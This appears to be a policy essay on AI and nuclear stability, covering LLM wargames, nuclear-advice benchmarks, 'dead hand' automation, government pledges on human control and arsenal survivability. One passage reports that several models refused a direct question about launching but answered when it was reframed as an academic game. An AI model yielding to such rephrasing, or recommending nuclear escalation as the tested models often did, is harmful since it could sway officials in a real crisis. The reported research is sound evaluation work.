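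Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour more than anything else. In scenarios with no deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games and won none of its games against other models. In scenarios with a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75%. A government that tested a model only without deadlines might therefore misjudge the advice it would give in a real crisis, although Payne notes that the scenarios also differed in other ways.

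The rules rewarded escalation. Each turn, the side that took the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and enough territory won the game. A model that held back usually lost. Many of the choices may therefore only show that the models understood how to win, and are weak evidence of whether they would recommend nuclear use to a real government. No people played the same game, so the study cannot show whether the models were more aggressive than human leaders would be. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence and that newer models may behave differently.

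*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler test with many more responses. Specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, including 76 about escalation. The researchers put real countries into the scenarios and gave each resulting question to eight models five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models could choose no escalation, a conventional threat or attack, or a nuclear threat or attack.

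The eight models chose a nuclear threat or attack between 8% and 23% of the time, and almost all of these choices were threats. Gemini chose a nuclear attack more often than any other model, in 1.9% of its answers, but it also chose no escalation more often than any other, in 58%. Seven of the models were most likely to choose a nuclear option when advising North Korea.

These results look much less alarming than Payne's, partly because they are based on single answers, while Payne counted games in which nuclear weapons were used at least once. Payne's games had about 31 decisions each, so a 2% chance of nuclear use at every decision would lead to at least one use in about 47% of games. Payne's scoring rules and fictional leaders may account for much of the remaining difference.

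Jensen and colleagues also found that the models often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. All five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation questions, even though only the order of the options changed. An official who asked once could not know whether the next answer would be different. The researchers recommend asking repeatedly, changing the order of the options and testing different countries.

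The language a model reasons in also affects its advice. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Touchent tested nine models on a crisis between two invented countries, only one of which had nuclear weapons, varying only the language. Jensen and colleagues report that some of the models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several models refused to answer when Touchent asked directly whether to launch, but all nine answered when the same decision appeared as a move in an academic game. Refusals therefore offer weak protection against a user who rephrases the question.

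These tests give good reasons not to rely on a language model's advice about nuclear use. But none measured how much that advice influences an official who also has colleagues, intelligence reports and a fear of dying, and that influence matters most for a real decision.

### What the Soviet "Dead Hand" did to stability

The Soviet Union built a semi-automatic launch system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. As Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, once the leaders switched it on, sensors for radiation, ground shocks and air pressure monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear explosion. If they detected one and the system's link to the leadership no longer worked, it passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker. Lowther and McGiffin describe a more automatic version, which, after losing contact with the leaders, launched missiles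 that broadcast authorisation codes to the remaining nuclear forces. They cite a former Russian missile commander who said that Perimeter still works and that Russia has improved it.

Perimeter makes nuclear forces more survivable by raising the chance that launch orders get through. Suppose 20 missiles survive an attack and launch orders have a 50% chance of getting through, so that ten are launched on average. A backup that works nine times out of ten when normal orders fail raises that chance to 95% and the average to 19. An enemy gains much less by killing the leaders. The leaders also have less reason to fire on an uncertain warning, because they expect their forces to retaliate even if they die.

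Perimeter also creates a new way for a mistaken launch to happen. Its sensors looked for an explosion on the ground, so a false alarm like the one in 1983 could not have triggered it. But a nuclear accident or a single weapon might trigger it if a technical fault or a cyber attack had also cut the link. This combination is very unlikely in peacetime but more likely in a war, which is also when leaders would have switched the system on.

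The same system can therefore discourage a deliberate attack and increase the risk of an accidental one. Survivability explains only the first effect. Which effect matters more depends on the design. Perimeter was probably among the less dangerous designs because it waited for an explosion and, by Schwartz and Horowitz's account, left the final decision to a person. A system that launched on a warning alone would have neither safeguard.

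### Should the United States build one?

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, proposed a system of this more dangerous kind. They argued that stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons were reducing the time for a presidential decision to six minutes or less, so an enemy might hope to destroy the American command system before it could respond. They considered three other solutions:

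- The United States could build forces able to absorb a first strike, for example by putting land-based missiles on roads and railways. This would mean accepting many American deaths before retaliating.
- It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent, a policy they called contrary to American values.
- It could place its own missiles close to its rivals, leaving them equally short of time, and hope that this would push them towards arms control.

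Their fourth option was an AI system that would detect an attack, choose a response from a list the president had already approved, and order the launch. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) described this as giving AI control over the launch button.

Lowther and McGiffin's later article clarified the president's role. After taking office, a president would work through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. During an attack, the system in manual mode would suggest the response chosen for the most similar scenario and wait for a decision. In automatic mode, it would carry out that response itself. A president could switch to automatic mode in a crisis and tell the enemy, to try to deter an attack.

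Supporters of this design say it avoids giving AI the authority to decide, because the president chooses the responses in advance. But in automatic mode the software would still decide whether an attack was real and which scenario it matched. Soviet warning software got the first of those judgements wrong in 1983, and in automatic mode there would be no officer like Petrov to question it.

Lowther and McGiffin point out that presidents do not take part in the regular nuclear exercises, so a president might have to choose a response in under ten minutes without ever having practised. The most useful part of their proposal, having presidents rehearse these decisions in peacetime, does not require automation.

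The argument from lost time is also weaker than it looks for the United States, because its submarines could still retaliate after a very fast attack. The remaining problem is who would give the order if the attack killed the president. Presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan dealt with this by delegating launch authority to officers in some circumstances. Delegation carries a risk of unauthorised use but keeps people in charge.

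Lowther and McGiffin themselves acknowledged serious problems. An AI can't learn nuclear war by playing it repeatedly, as it can with the board game Go. They wrote that AI's failures are "numerous", and that its help might be small if the president had only six minutes. Even writers who think AI can strengthen deterrence generally oppose automated launch. Schwartz and Horowitz quote two of them, Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, who want a human to make every decision about targeting and using nuclear weapons.

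### Do automated threats frighten people more?

A state could also automate its weapons to win concessions. Nuclear threats are hard to believe when carrying them out would bring devastating retaliation. Schelling compared nuclear standoffs to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel is more likely to win, because the other driver knows the car won't turn. Schwartz and Horowitz suspected that handing a launch decision to a computer might make a nuclear threat more believable in the same way.

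Two experiments in Britain compared nuclear threats with and without automated launch, using a story set in 2030 in which Russia invades Estonia. Participants first read a vague warning from President Putin against NATO strikes on Russian forces, then an explicit threat to use at least one nuclear weapon against Britain and other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft. In one version Putin kept control of the launch, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically when Russia's sensors detected the NATO action. In the September 2023 experiment, 800 members of the public each read one version. In the October 2024 experiment, 117 members of parliament read both.

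Explicit threats worked better than vague ones. The share of the public who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon rose from 35% to 56%, and support for crossing Putin's red line fell from 54% to 45%. Automation added to the effect:

| Effect of automation, compared with Putin in control | 800 members of the public | 117 members of parliament |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia carries out the threat | Up 12.3 percentage points | Up 0.6 points, not statistically significant |
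| Opposition to crossing the red line | 20% strongly opposed, compared with 10.9% | Up 0.18 on a seven-point scale, statistically significant |
| Estimated chance of accidental nuclear use | Up more than 13 points | Up 1.6 points, not statistically significant |

The wording may explain part of the difference between the two groups. The first public version stressed that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz left that sentence out of the experiment with members of parliament and out of a second public experiment with about 1,060 people. In the second public experiment, automation still made the threat more believable, but its effect on people's willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

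Members of parliament were more willing to back down from an automated threat, even though they did not think automation made nuclear use more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members may have felt less sure of their estimates and wanted to avoid the worst outcome, or may have thought that backing down from a computer would be easier to justify to voters.

The evidence that automation helps a state making threats is weak for politicians, the group that matters most. All participants in the experiment were also told that British and American intelligence had confirmed the automated system was on. A real government could rarely be so sure, and Russia could secretly switch the system off again, so it would never fully give up control over whether to launch.

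Even a small advantage from automation could tempt a state whose nuclear forces are safe from attack. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) call the Soviet Perimeter system fundamentally defensive because it was meant to guarantee retaliation, but warn that a state could instead use automation to protect a conquest. Making nuclear forces more survivable would not remove that motive.

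### What governments have promised

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will control the use of nuclear weapons. Israel and North Korea have not. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects the statements:

| State | What it has said |
|---|---|
| United States | A human will remain "in the loop" for informing and executing the president's decisions (2022, repeated in May 2026) |
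| Britain and France | Humans will control all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use (2022, in a joint paper with the United States) |
| China | Humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024, with the United States) |
| Russia | Human involvement and judgement play a decisive role (2026) |
| India | Decisions on nuclear weapons will remain under human control (2026) |
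| Pakistan | It supports human control and urges all nuclear-armed states to endorse it |

The American, British and French promises cover information given to leaders as well as the launch itself, so they would restrict AI in warning and advice. Presidents Biden and Xi's November 2024 statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so a leader could comply with it while relying entirely on an AI's assessment. Perimeter might also comply with that statement, if an officer in a bunker really makes the last decision. Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode would be hard to reconcile with any of these promises.

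The two presidents' statement was still useful as the first US-China agreement on the subject. The two countries have since moved towards a broader but vaguer understanding. After President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that this appeared in no written statement. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), China's state news agency quoted Xi only as saying that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding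 would work.

A promise of human control is also hard to verify, because an outsider can't tell by examining a missile whether a person or a program would order its launch. Russia has objected to putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that they have no clear legal definition. The Arms Control Association says that nuclear-armed states have held no sustained talks on putting the principle into practice, and wants them to begin with a formal commitment and technical discussions on automatic "firebreaks".

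Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) presents a more hopeful picture of AI than of arms control in general. It argues that agreements could remain useful even as AI changes quickly, because armed forces take years to adopt new technology. The American military seems to fit this pattern. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, report that nuclear uses of AI are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, apart from some work such as protecting the command system from hackers. The Pentagon has concentrated on using AI for office work, planning and intelligence analysis, and used it to support the last two in its recent operations against Iran. AI may therefore shape the intelligence a president sees in a nuclear crisis well before it has any part in a launch.

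## Why the same technology threatens some arsenals more than others

A launch system that mistakes a false alarm for an attack is dangerous in any country, but the harm done by better satellites, warheads and missile defences depends heavily on the arsenal they face. A comparison of two invented countries illustrates this.

Country A has 500 warheads on land and 500 at sea, on submarines that nobody can find. Country B has 50 mobile launchers with one warhead each. At first an attacker can destroy half of the land-based weapons in either country. Then the attacker's satellites, software and guidance improve, and it can destroy 95% of them. A's surviving warheads fall from 750 to 525, and B's from 25 to 2.5.

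The table adds the rest of the survival formula one step at a time, first defences that intercept half of the surviving warheads, then a 10% chance that the command system fails and no launch order gets through. It treats each launcher's fate as independent of the others.

| Conditions | A: average warheads that arrive | A: chance that none arrives | B: average warheads that arrive | B: chance that none arrives |
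|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker destroys 50% on land | 750 | Almost zero | 25 | Almost zero |
| Attacker destroys 95% on land | 525 | Almost zero | 2.5 | 8% |
| The same, and defences stop half | 262.5 | Almost zero | 1.25 | 28% |
| The same, and command fails one time in ten | 236 | 10% | 1.1 | 35% |

The improvement on land reduces A's surviving warheads by 30% and B's by 90%. Submarines account for most of the difference, but arsenal size matters too. Without its submarines, A would still have 25 surviving warheads after the improvement, as many as B had before it.

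A defence with only twenty interceptors would widen the gap further. If none missed, they would cut A's 525 survivors to 505 and nearly always stop all of B's.

Command failure is the exception, because A's extra 950 warheads are useless if the order never arrives. Both countries therefore have at least a 10% chance of not retaliating, and for A this accounts for almost all of the risk. A large nuclear power would thus gain more from a second, independent way of sending orders than from another hundred missiles.

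B can recover in several ways, some better than others. It would need 500 launchers to have 25 survive again. Putting three warheads on each missile would raise the average number of surviving warheads from 2.5 to 7.5, but the chance that no launcher survives would still be 8%. Decoys that cut the attacker's success rate from 95% to 80% would leave ten launchers on average and make it almost impossible for the attacker to destroy them all.

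### The United States and Russia

The United States and Russia both resemble A. Rethink Priorities' *Would US and Russian nuclear forces survive a first strike*, written while New START still limited both arsenals, estimated that about 990 to 1,500 American warheads and about 450 to 1,240 Russian ones would survive. Glaser and Fetter cite estimates that 40 warheads would kill a fifth of the American population, and even the lowest Russian figure is about eleven times that number.

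The American silos hold less than a quarter of the country's deployed warheads, so even an attacker who destroyed all 400 silos would face devastating retaliation from the sea. Age may be a more ordinary weakness, because a missile that fails to launch reduces retaliation as much as one the enemy has destroyed. The Washington think tank CNAS (2022) warned that the United States had put off replacing its delivery systems for three decades and that many were nearing the end of their planned service lives.

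Russia keeps a larger share of its warheads on land, where better tracking and accuracy matter more, but it may also gain from new technology. In *Strategic Stability and Emerging Russian and Chinese Technologies*, Krause, Peh and Warren expect Russia to build AI into its warning systems, which Russian leaders believe would make their arsenal less vulnerable, and say it may use autonomous weapons to guard missile silos against saboteurs. They report that Chinese analysts, by contrast, fear AI could undermine their country's second strike. Both attitudes make sense because Russia has enough weapons to treat AI mainly as extra protection, while China, with about a seventh as many warheads in its stockpile, has less room for error.

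### Smaller arsenals

North Korea is the closest real case to B. SIPRI estimates that it has about 60 warheads, and it relies heavily on mobile launchers but has little room to hide them. If one nuclear warhead can destroy launchers across 79 square kilometres, as in the earlier barrage example, covering all of North Korea would take about 1,500 warheads, and covering China would take about 120,000. Neither barrage would be sensible, but the comparison shows how much less ground a searcher has to watch in North Korea.

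North Korea has responded to the risk to its command system with a law, adopted in September 2022, that says a nuclear strike will follow "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers that system. Like the Soviet Perimeter system, this makes killing the country's leaders less attractive and a mistaken launch more likely. It also means that a rival could endanger itself by finding launchers or hacking networks. CNAS advised the United States to strengthen crisis stability with North Korea as well as deterrence.

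Pakistan has more warheads, about 170, but SIPRI counts none of them as deployed. Storing warheads away from launchers makes accidents and theft less likely, but it can undo the benefit of having many launchers. Suppose B keeps its 50 warheads in five depots, and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each depot. On average 2.5 warheads still survive, but the chance that none survives rises from 8% to 77%. Pakistan would therefore want to move its warheads out early in a crisis, while India might be watching for that move and be unsure what it meant.

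India has to plan against both Pakistan and China. Bommakanti and Desai (2021), in *China’s Nuclear Ambiguity and its Implications for India*, argue that China's rivalry with the United States is forcing it to rethink what it needs for effective deterrence. The forces China builds to survive an American attack can also reach India. American satellites designed for a war over Taiwan could therefore lead China, then India, then Pakistan to build more missiles. None of these steps is automatic, and India has an alternative in the missile submarines it has begun to put into service.

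Britain and France have only a few hundred warheads each but worry much less about satellites. Britain has no nuclear weapons on land-based launchers and keeps one of its four missile submarines at sea at all times. France also keeps one at sea, but it has nuclear-armed aircraft as well. If a surprise attack destroyed everything in port, Britain could retaliate only with the submarine at sea, and only if the enemy had not found it. For now, an enemy is very unlikely to find it, but a real advance in submarine detection could threaten Britain's entire deterrent while barely affecting North Korea's.

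Command is less of a problem for Britain than the formula suggests. Each prime minister writes sealed instructions for the submarine commanders to open if an attack has destroyed the government, so Britain can retaliate without a working link to London. This provides a second way to give the order, but it delegates a small amount of authority to the commanders.

Ellison and colleagues see China's growing arsenal as a less direct danger to Britain and France. The United States must now plan for Russia, China and North Korea at once, so it may have fewer nuclear forces to spare for Europe. Britain's and France's small arsenals may then have to deter more by themselves, even though their submarines are no easier to find.

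### Who holds the technology, and who can respond

Press observes that countries are adopting the new sensors and guidance systems at different rates. The United States leads in many of them, although the most important ones are spreading. A system's effect also depends on which country owns it.

Satellites that track trucks threaten some arsenals more than others. The United States has no land-based mobile missiles, so a Chinese constellation able to follow every truck in America would find no nuclear weapons that China could not already locate. The same satellites over India might find a good part of its arsenal. China may have such satellites soon. Fetter and Sankaran count more than 400 satellites that it launched in about two years as part of an effort to improve military surveillance and targeting. The cost of reaching low orbit has also fallen, from about $65,000 per kilogram on the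 Space Shuttle to about $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy.

Missile defence had this uneven effect during the Cold War. A 1972 treaty and a later protocol limited the Soviet Union to 100 interceptors around Moscow. Those interceptors were a minor nuisance to the United States, which had thousands of warheads. Britain had only a few submarines and thought the defence might stop many of the warheads it could fire at Moscow, so it spent about £1 billion on a programme called Chevaline to help them get through.

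Rivals also differ in how well they can respond. The Soviet Union spent roughly 15–17% of its national product on its armed forces, according to Ellison and colleagues. China spends just under 2%, so it could expand its forces for years without straining its economy. North Korea could hardly build the 500 launchers that B would need.

Crew skill also affects how easily mobile missiles can be tracked. MacDonald (2023) argues in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* that existing research vastly underestimates how hard launchers are to track because it assumes crews will operate them badly. A well-trained crew that knows roughly when satellites will pass can stop, hide and change route at the right moments. This helps countries with the money and fuel to practise, which generally have larger arsenals.

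### China was once close to B

China's arsenal has changed more than any other, so it is the best real test of these arguments. In Wu's modelling of 1984, 2000 and 2010, China was especially exposed in 2000, when only a small number of its missiles, all liquid-fuelled and at fixed sites, could reach the continental United States. By 2010 it also had mobile solid-fuel missiles, which can launch faster. Even then, in Wu's model, China could not be sure of landing a single warhead on the United States.

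China could have made its nuclear arsenal more survivable sooner. Wu (2019) attributes the delay to a Chinese philosophy that relied on the taboo against using nuclear weapons and put political control ahead of survivability. China kept its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime, which made an unauthorised launch very difficult but left its forces less time to escape an attack.

Wu, who worked as a missile engineer for six years before turning to political science, does not expect that weakness to return. Wu thinks it highly unlikely that the United States could push China's deterrent below its 2010 level, given China's economy and technical skill. In *Merits of Uncertainty*, Wu added that American advances in counterforce and missile defence would probably require China to keep improving its forces, "if necessary, quantitatively".

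Glaser doubts that the United States can escape retaliation, and he is more confident about large powers in general. By his standard, tens or low hundreds of warheads could do truly catastrophic damage. If 5% of an arsenal survived, China would have 31 of its 620 warheads left, and a country with 1,000 would have 50. In the mid-2010s, when China had roughly 250 warheads, it would have had about 12 left.

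Press thinks the trend favours the side hunting for launchers and submarines, because AI improves as it trains on more data about them. He adds that even those who doubt AI's effect concede that the people who operate nuclear forces will be less confident that those forces can survive. This loss of confidence may matter more for China's decisions than whether the hunt would succeed.

### Why China is building more

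In 2021, researchers using satellite photographs found that China was building more than 300 new missile silos. The US Department of Defense expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, up from about 620 now. China's leaders have not explained the build-up in detail, and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2024) reported that international experts were divided over it.

One explanation is that China wants to restore its second strike. *Assuring Assured Retaliation* (Cunningham and Fravel, 2015) warned that American advances could create strong pressure on China to expand its forces or adopt a riskier posture such as launch on warning. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) noted that building more weapons is one way to offset better tracking. Both deserve some weight because they were published before the silos came to light in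 2021.

China's silos also make sense as a way to survive an attack. An attacker using two warheads on each of 300 silos would need 600. At the 96% success rate estimated for modern American missiles, about 12 silos would survive. The attack would use up a third of the 1,770 warheads that the United States has deployed. If each dispersed mobile launcher took 36 warheads, the remaining 1,170 or so would be enough for about 32 launchers, even if the United States kept nothing back to deter Russia. China has reportedly loaded only a little over 100 of the silos, but an attacker who can't tell which ones are full has to hit them all.

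Chinese experts have complained for years that American missile defences could intercept whatever missiles China had left after a first strike. The think tank CEPA considers American decisions the main influence on China's nuclear posture and gives President Trump's missile shield, Golden Dome, as an example. But Trump ordered the shield in 2025, so it can't explain the silos China was already digging in 2021. Older American defences might explain them, and Golden Dome could affect what China builds next.

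Other explanations concern what China wants beyond safety. The National Institute for Public Policy (2024) compares several. Chinese officials may see nuclear weapons as part of the country's overall power, or as a status symbol that a great power needs. China may also want a stronger arsenal to discourage the United States from using nuclear weapons to stop a conventional invasion of Taiwan. Cheng (2026), in *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture*, thinks China is probably considering more tactical nuclear weapons, partly to have more freedom of action in such a war.

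Some of what China is building fits these explanations better than the first. It still builds Jin-class submarines, though they are noisy, and has given its bombers a nuclear role, though Asia Times describes them as limited by their range and lack of stealth. These submarines and bombers do little to guarantee retaliation against the United States, but they make China look more like the other great nuclear powers.

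China is probably expanding its arsenal mostly because it fears losing its ability to strike back after a nuclear attack, since the silos, the largest part of the build-up, do the most to improve survivability. But its motives are hard to separate, because a missile that survives an American attack also protects an invasion fleet and adds to China's prestige. In *The Bomb is Back*, Zhao (2026) warns that the myth of Chinese nuclear restraint obscures the dangers of the expansion, and those dangers would remain even if China's motive were defensive.

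American officials have seen China's silos as a threat. In 2021 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, warned that China could acquire a "de facto first-strike capability" if it kept adding long-range missiles. China does not yet have enough warheads for this, since aiming two at each of the 400 American silos would take 800. With 1,000 warheads in 2030, China could attack every American silo this way and have 200 left, but it would still face the American submarines at sea. Cheng thinks China probably does not aim for parity with the United States.

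China's actions after 2030 may help settle the argument over its motives. If it mainly wants to be sure of retaliating, its buildup should slow once enough warheads would survive an attack, although better American tracking or defences would raise the number it needs. If it keeps building well beyond that point, or greatly expands its plutonium production, status or superiority becomes a more convincing motive. The United States could make China's motives harder to judge by loading its reserve warheads onto missiles, because China might then keep building just to be sure of retaliating.

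### Cheap drones against nuclear bombers

An attacker can also reach a nuclear force without advanced technology. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked four Russian air bases with 117 small drones. Its agents had hidden the drones in wooden cabins on lorries, which were driven close to the bases. Operators then opened the cabin roofs by remote control and launched the drones. One base, Belaya in Siberia, is more than 4,000 km from Ukraine. President Zelenskiy said the operation had taken about a year and a half to prepare.

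Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that about 20 were hit, and about ten of those destroyed. Both counts include other types of aircraft as well as long-range bombers. Russia lost about seven long-range bombers.

Little of the equipment was new. Soldiers on both sides use similar drones every day, and the operators controlled the ones in this attack over Russia's mobile phone network. Ukraine's security service said that some drones lost their signal and completed the attack using AI, but people flew most of the mission. The bombers were easy to find and destroy because they stood in the open on known airfields, and a small explosive can set a fuelled aircraft on fire. Distance had protected them until lorries carried the drones close to the airfields.

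Russia's published nuclear doctrine allows it to consider using nuclear weapons if an enemy attacks sites whose loss would disrupt its nuclear retaliation. But it did not do so, and no public evidence shows that it raised the alert level of its nuclear missiles. Russian and Ukrainian negotiators met in Istanbul the next day as planned. On 4 June President Putin told President Trump that Russia would have to respond, and within days Russia fired large numbers of conventional missiles and drones at Ukrainian cities. It also moved many of its bombers to other bases.

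Russia had good reasons not to treat the attack as the start of a disarming strike. Most of its deployed warheads are on missiles, which the drones did not hit. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons to follow up with, and it had an obvious conventional motive, because Russia had been using the same bombers to launch cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities.

A smaller nuclear power might react less calmly. If B kept its 50 launchers parked in garrisons, a similar raid that destroyed ten of them would eliminate a fifth of its arsenal in an afternoon. Its leaders might not know whether more lorries were on the way, or whether a nuclear-armed rival had sent them. The method isn't limited to one war. Israel used smuggled drones in Iran less than two weeks after the original raid.

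Shelters, guards and searches of nearby lorries would make another such attack harder, and would cost little compared with a new missile force. Russia could also spread its bombers over more airfields without causing much alarm, but a small nuclear power that dispersed its launchers might seem to be preparing to fire.

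## How experts rank the technologies and why they disagree

How dangerous a technology is depends heavily on the arsenal it faces, but surveys usually ask experts to rate technologies without naming an attacker or a target. The answers are still useful because they show what the people who advise governments believe, and even a mistaken fear of a rival's weapons can be dangerous.

### The 2025 Hague survey

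Ellison and colleagues asked 25 specialists in strategic stability, deterrence and disarmament to assess five technologies: hypersonic missiles, cyber tools, AI, space capabilities (satellites and weapons that attack them) and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. The experts came from Europe, North America, South Asia, East Asia and South Africa. For each of eight military tasks, they scored each technology's impact on stability from 1 (lowest) to 5 (greatest). The table shows the percentage who gave a 4 or 5.

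| Task | Hypersonic missiles | Space capabilities | Cyber tools | AI | Directed energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First strike on warning of an attack | 68% | 62% | 24% | 24% | 14% |
| Surprise attack "from the blue" | 56% | 47% | 14% | 19% | 9% |
| Disrupting an enemy's targeting and analysis | 16% | 81% | 52% | 66% | 5% |
| Deceiving an enemy's sensors | 4% | 38% | 52% | 52% | 19% |
| Disrupting communications | 24% | 85% | 81% | 42% | 38% |
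| Delegating launch authority | 0% | 19% | 19% | 42% | 0% |
| Concealing forces | 4% | 42% | 19% | 28% | 19% |
| Protecting forces | 20% | 47% | 23% | 19% | 33% |

Hypersonic missiles lead in the two attack tasks and are at or near the bottom in the other six. Space capabilities lead in four tasks. A simple average across the eight tasks puts space capabilities first at 53%, AI and cyber tools at about 36% each, and hypersonic missiles fourth at 24%. Few strategists would accept weighting hiding a launcher the same as destroying one, but the two attack tasks would need about 84% of the total weight for hypersonic missiles to overtake space capabilities.

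The sample is also smaller than it looks. Ellison and colleagues do not report how many experts answered each question, but their percentages fit 25 answers for hypersonic missiles and 21 for every other technology. On the first-strike task, 17 of 25 experts would then have given hypersonic missiles a high score (4 or 5), and 13 of 21 would have given space capabilities one. Four people apparently scored only hypersonic missiles. If all four gave high scores, the lead over space capabilities disappears, because each technology got 13 high scores from the other 21 experts. The lead over AI holds up better, since it would still be 13 high scores to 5.

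Ellison and colleagues define the first-strike task as a rapid disarming attack in response to warning of an enemy attack. Because this definition includes speed, it favors the faster weapon.

They say AI and cyber tools score low in the attack tasks because experts see both as aids to the weapons that destroy the targets. The scores depend partly on which technology an expert credits for a successful attack. Against mobile launchers, better search software could help an attacker more than a faster missile, but an expert who credits the missile, or the satellite that took the picture, will still give the software a low score.

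A high score means a large effect on stability, whether helpful or harmful. An expert who thinks satellites help a country's forces survive could give satellites a 5, and so could an expert who thinks they help an attacker.

### Two earlier surveys

For *Emerging technology and nuclear security* (2021), Onderco and Zutt surveyed 85 experts and interviewed 14 decision-makers. Most of the experts considered AI, cyber tools and hypersonic missiles all destabilising, and they ranked hypersonic missiles as the most disruptive, according to *Emerging Technology and Nuclear Security*, VCDNP's account of a talk the two gave in October 2020. The respondents also doubted that any of the three could replace nuclear weapons as a deterrent.

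VCDNP gives the number of experts as 427. If that was the number invited, only one in five replied, and those most worried about new weapons may have been the most likely to answer. This is a guess. By either count, the group was larger than the Hague survey's.

The article's subtitle refers to the "wisdom of the crowd", meaning that the average of many guesses is often more accurate than a single guess because errors cancel out. That works only if people make different errors. Nuclear specialists read many of the same articles, so even a large group of them can be wrong together. According to Inkstick's *When Emerging Technology and Nuclear Weapons Collide*, fears about new technology are probably exaggerated, because alarming publications and naturally cautious experts reinforce each other.

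Favaro (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Distortion*, used a more elaborate method to compare ten technologies. The 61 experts, 58% from policy and the rest from science and technology, considered a crisis between Britain and another nuclear-armed state within the next ten years. They answered 14 questions about each technology, such as whether it could help deliver a disarming first strike, whether it would spread false information, and what legal, financial or technical obstacles Britain would face in adopting it. A computer program then grouped technologies with similar patterns of scores.

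| Group | Technologies | Impact on a crisis | Feasibility for Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distort | Deepfakes; jamming satellites or faking their signals | Higher | Higher |
| Compress | Hypersonic missiles; AI-powered cyber operations; drone swarms; anti-satellite weapons; spacecraft that approach other satellites | Higher | Lower |
| Thwart | Directed-energy weapons | Lower | Lower |
| Illuminate | AI for surveillance; small surveillance satellites | Lower | Higher |

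Favaro grouped the technologies instead of ranking them in a single list because an average score would hide how each one affects a crisis. The first group corrupts the information that leaders rely on, the second speeds up a conflict, the third could blunt a nuclear attack, and the fourth gives leaders a better picture of events. The first group worried the experts most because it combined high impact with high feasibility.

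In *Emerging Technologies and Nuclear Stability* (2021), a summary for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, Favaro described the fourth group as an opportunity to make crises more stable. Yet other analysts fear that AI and small satellites, which are in that group, will expose mobile missiles. The British setting probably explains much of the difference. Britain has no mobile missiles to lose, and its leaders would benefit from a clearer view of the other side. Experts asked to imagine a crisis from Beijing might have ranked the same technologies among the most dangerous.

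The feasibility scores are similarly limited because they reflect how easily Britain, not its enemies, could adopt a technology. Hypersonic missiles therefore scored low even though Russia had put a nuclear glider on duty in 2019.

Both surveys record what experts believed five or six years ago, and their views on AI are probably the most outdated. Favaro wrote in 2021 that AI able to do any intellectual task a person can was still some way off, so the experts were mostly scoring programs built for a single job. Favaro also warned that specialists are susceptible to hype, and that the method scores technologies one at a time although they will probably affect stability in combination.

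### Comparing technologies without ranking them

Some analysts avoid rankings and ask the same questions about each technology. Chyba (2020), in *New Technologies & Strategic Stability*, arranges these questions along three axes: how quickly a technology advances and spreads, what it does to deterrence and defence, and how it affects decisions in a crisis. The table answers one question from each axis, based on Chyba's discussion.

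| Question | Hypersonic missiles | Cyber tools | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can rivals see how far a country has got? | Mostly, because missiles need flight tests | Rarely, before an attack | Not if governments keep their advances secret |
| Could a rival mistake its use for the start of a first strike? | Yes, because the target may be unclear until the last minutes | Yes, because spying can look like sabotage | Yes, if it helps satellites track mobile missiles |
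| Could it leave leaders with less time or worse information? | Possibly, though submarine missiles are already very fast | Yes, by corrupting warning data | Yes, by speeding up decisions and encouraging blind trust in machines |

Hypersonic missiles look the most manageable of the three technologies. A government that can watch its rival's missile tests has less reason to assume the worst, but it can't count secret advances in AI or hacking. Chyba also thinks a treaty limiting some kinds of hypersonic weapon is technically possible.

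Krause and colleagues ask whether a technology changes a country's real or perceived advantages, adds uncertainty, or makes it harder for governments to communicate. They conclude that Russia's hypersonic missiles do not change the strategic balance, because older Russian missiles could hit American silos and command posts just as effectively. The hypersonic Avangard, for example, is about as accurate as Russia's existing long-range missiles. They think Chinese hypersonic missiles are poorly suited to attacking American nuclear forces, but expect them to matter a great deal in a war in the Pacific, where they could get through regional missile defences and make it harder for the United States to protect its allies.

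Krause and colleagues directly challenge the Hague result. They argue that speed, range and accuracy affect military operations, but that analysts need a separate argument to show that these features change a government's strategic choices. Surveys about military tasks tend to leave out that argument.

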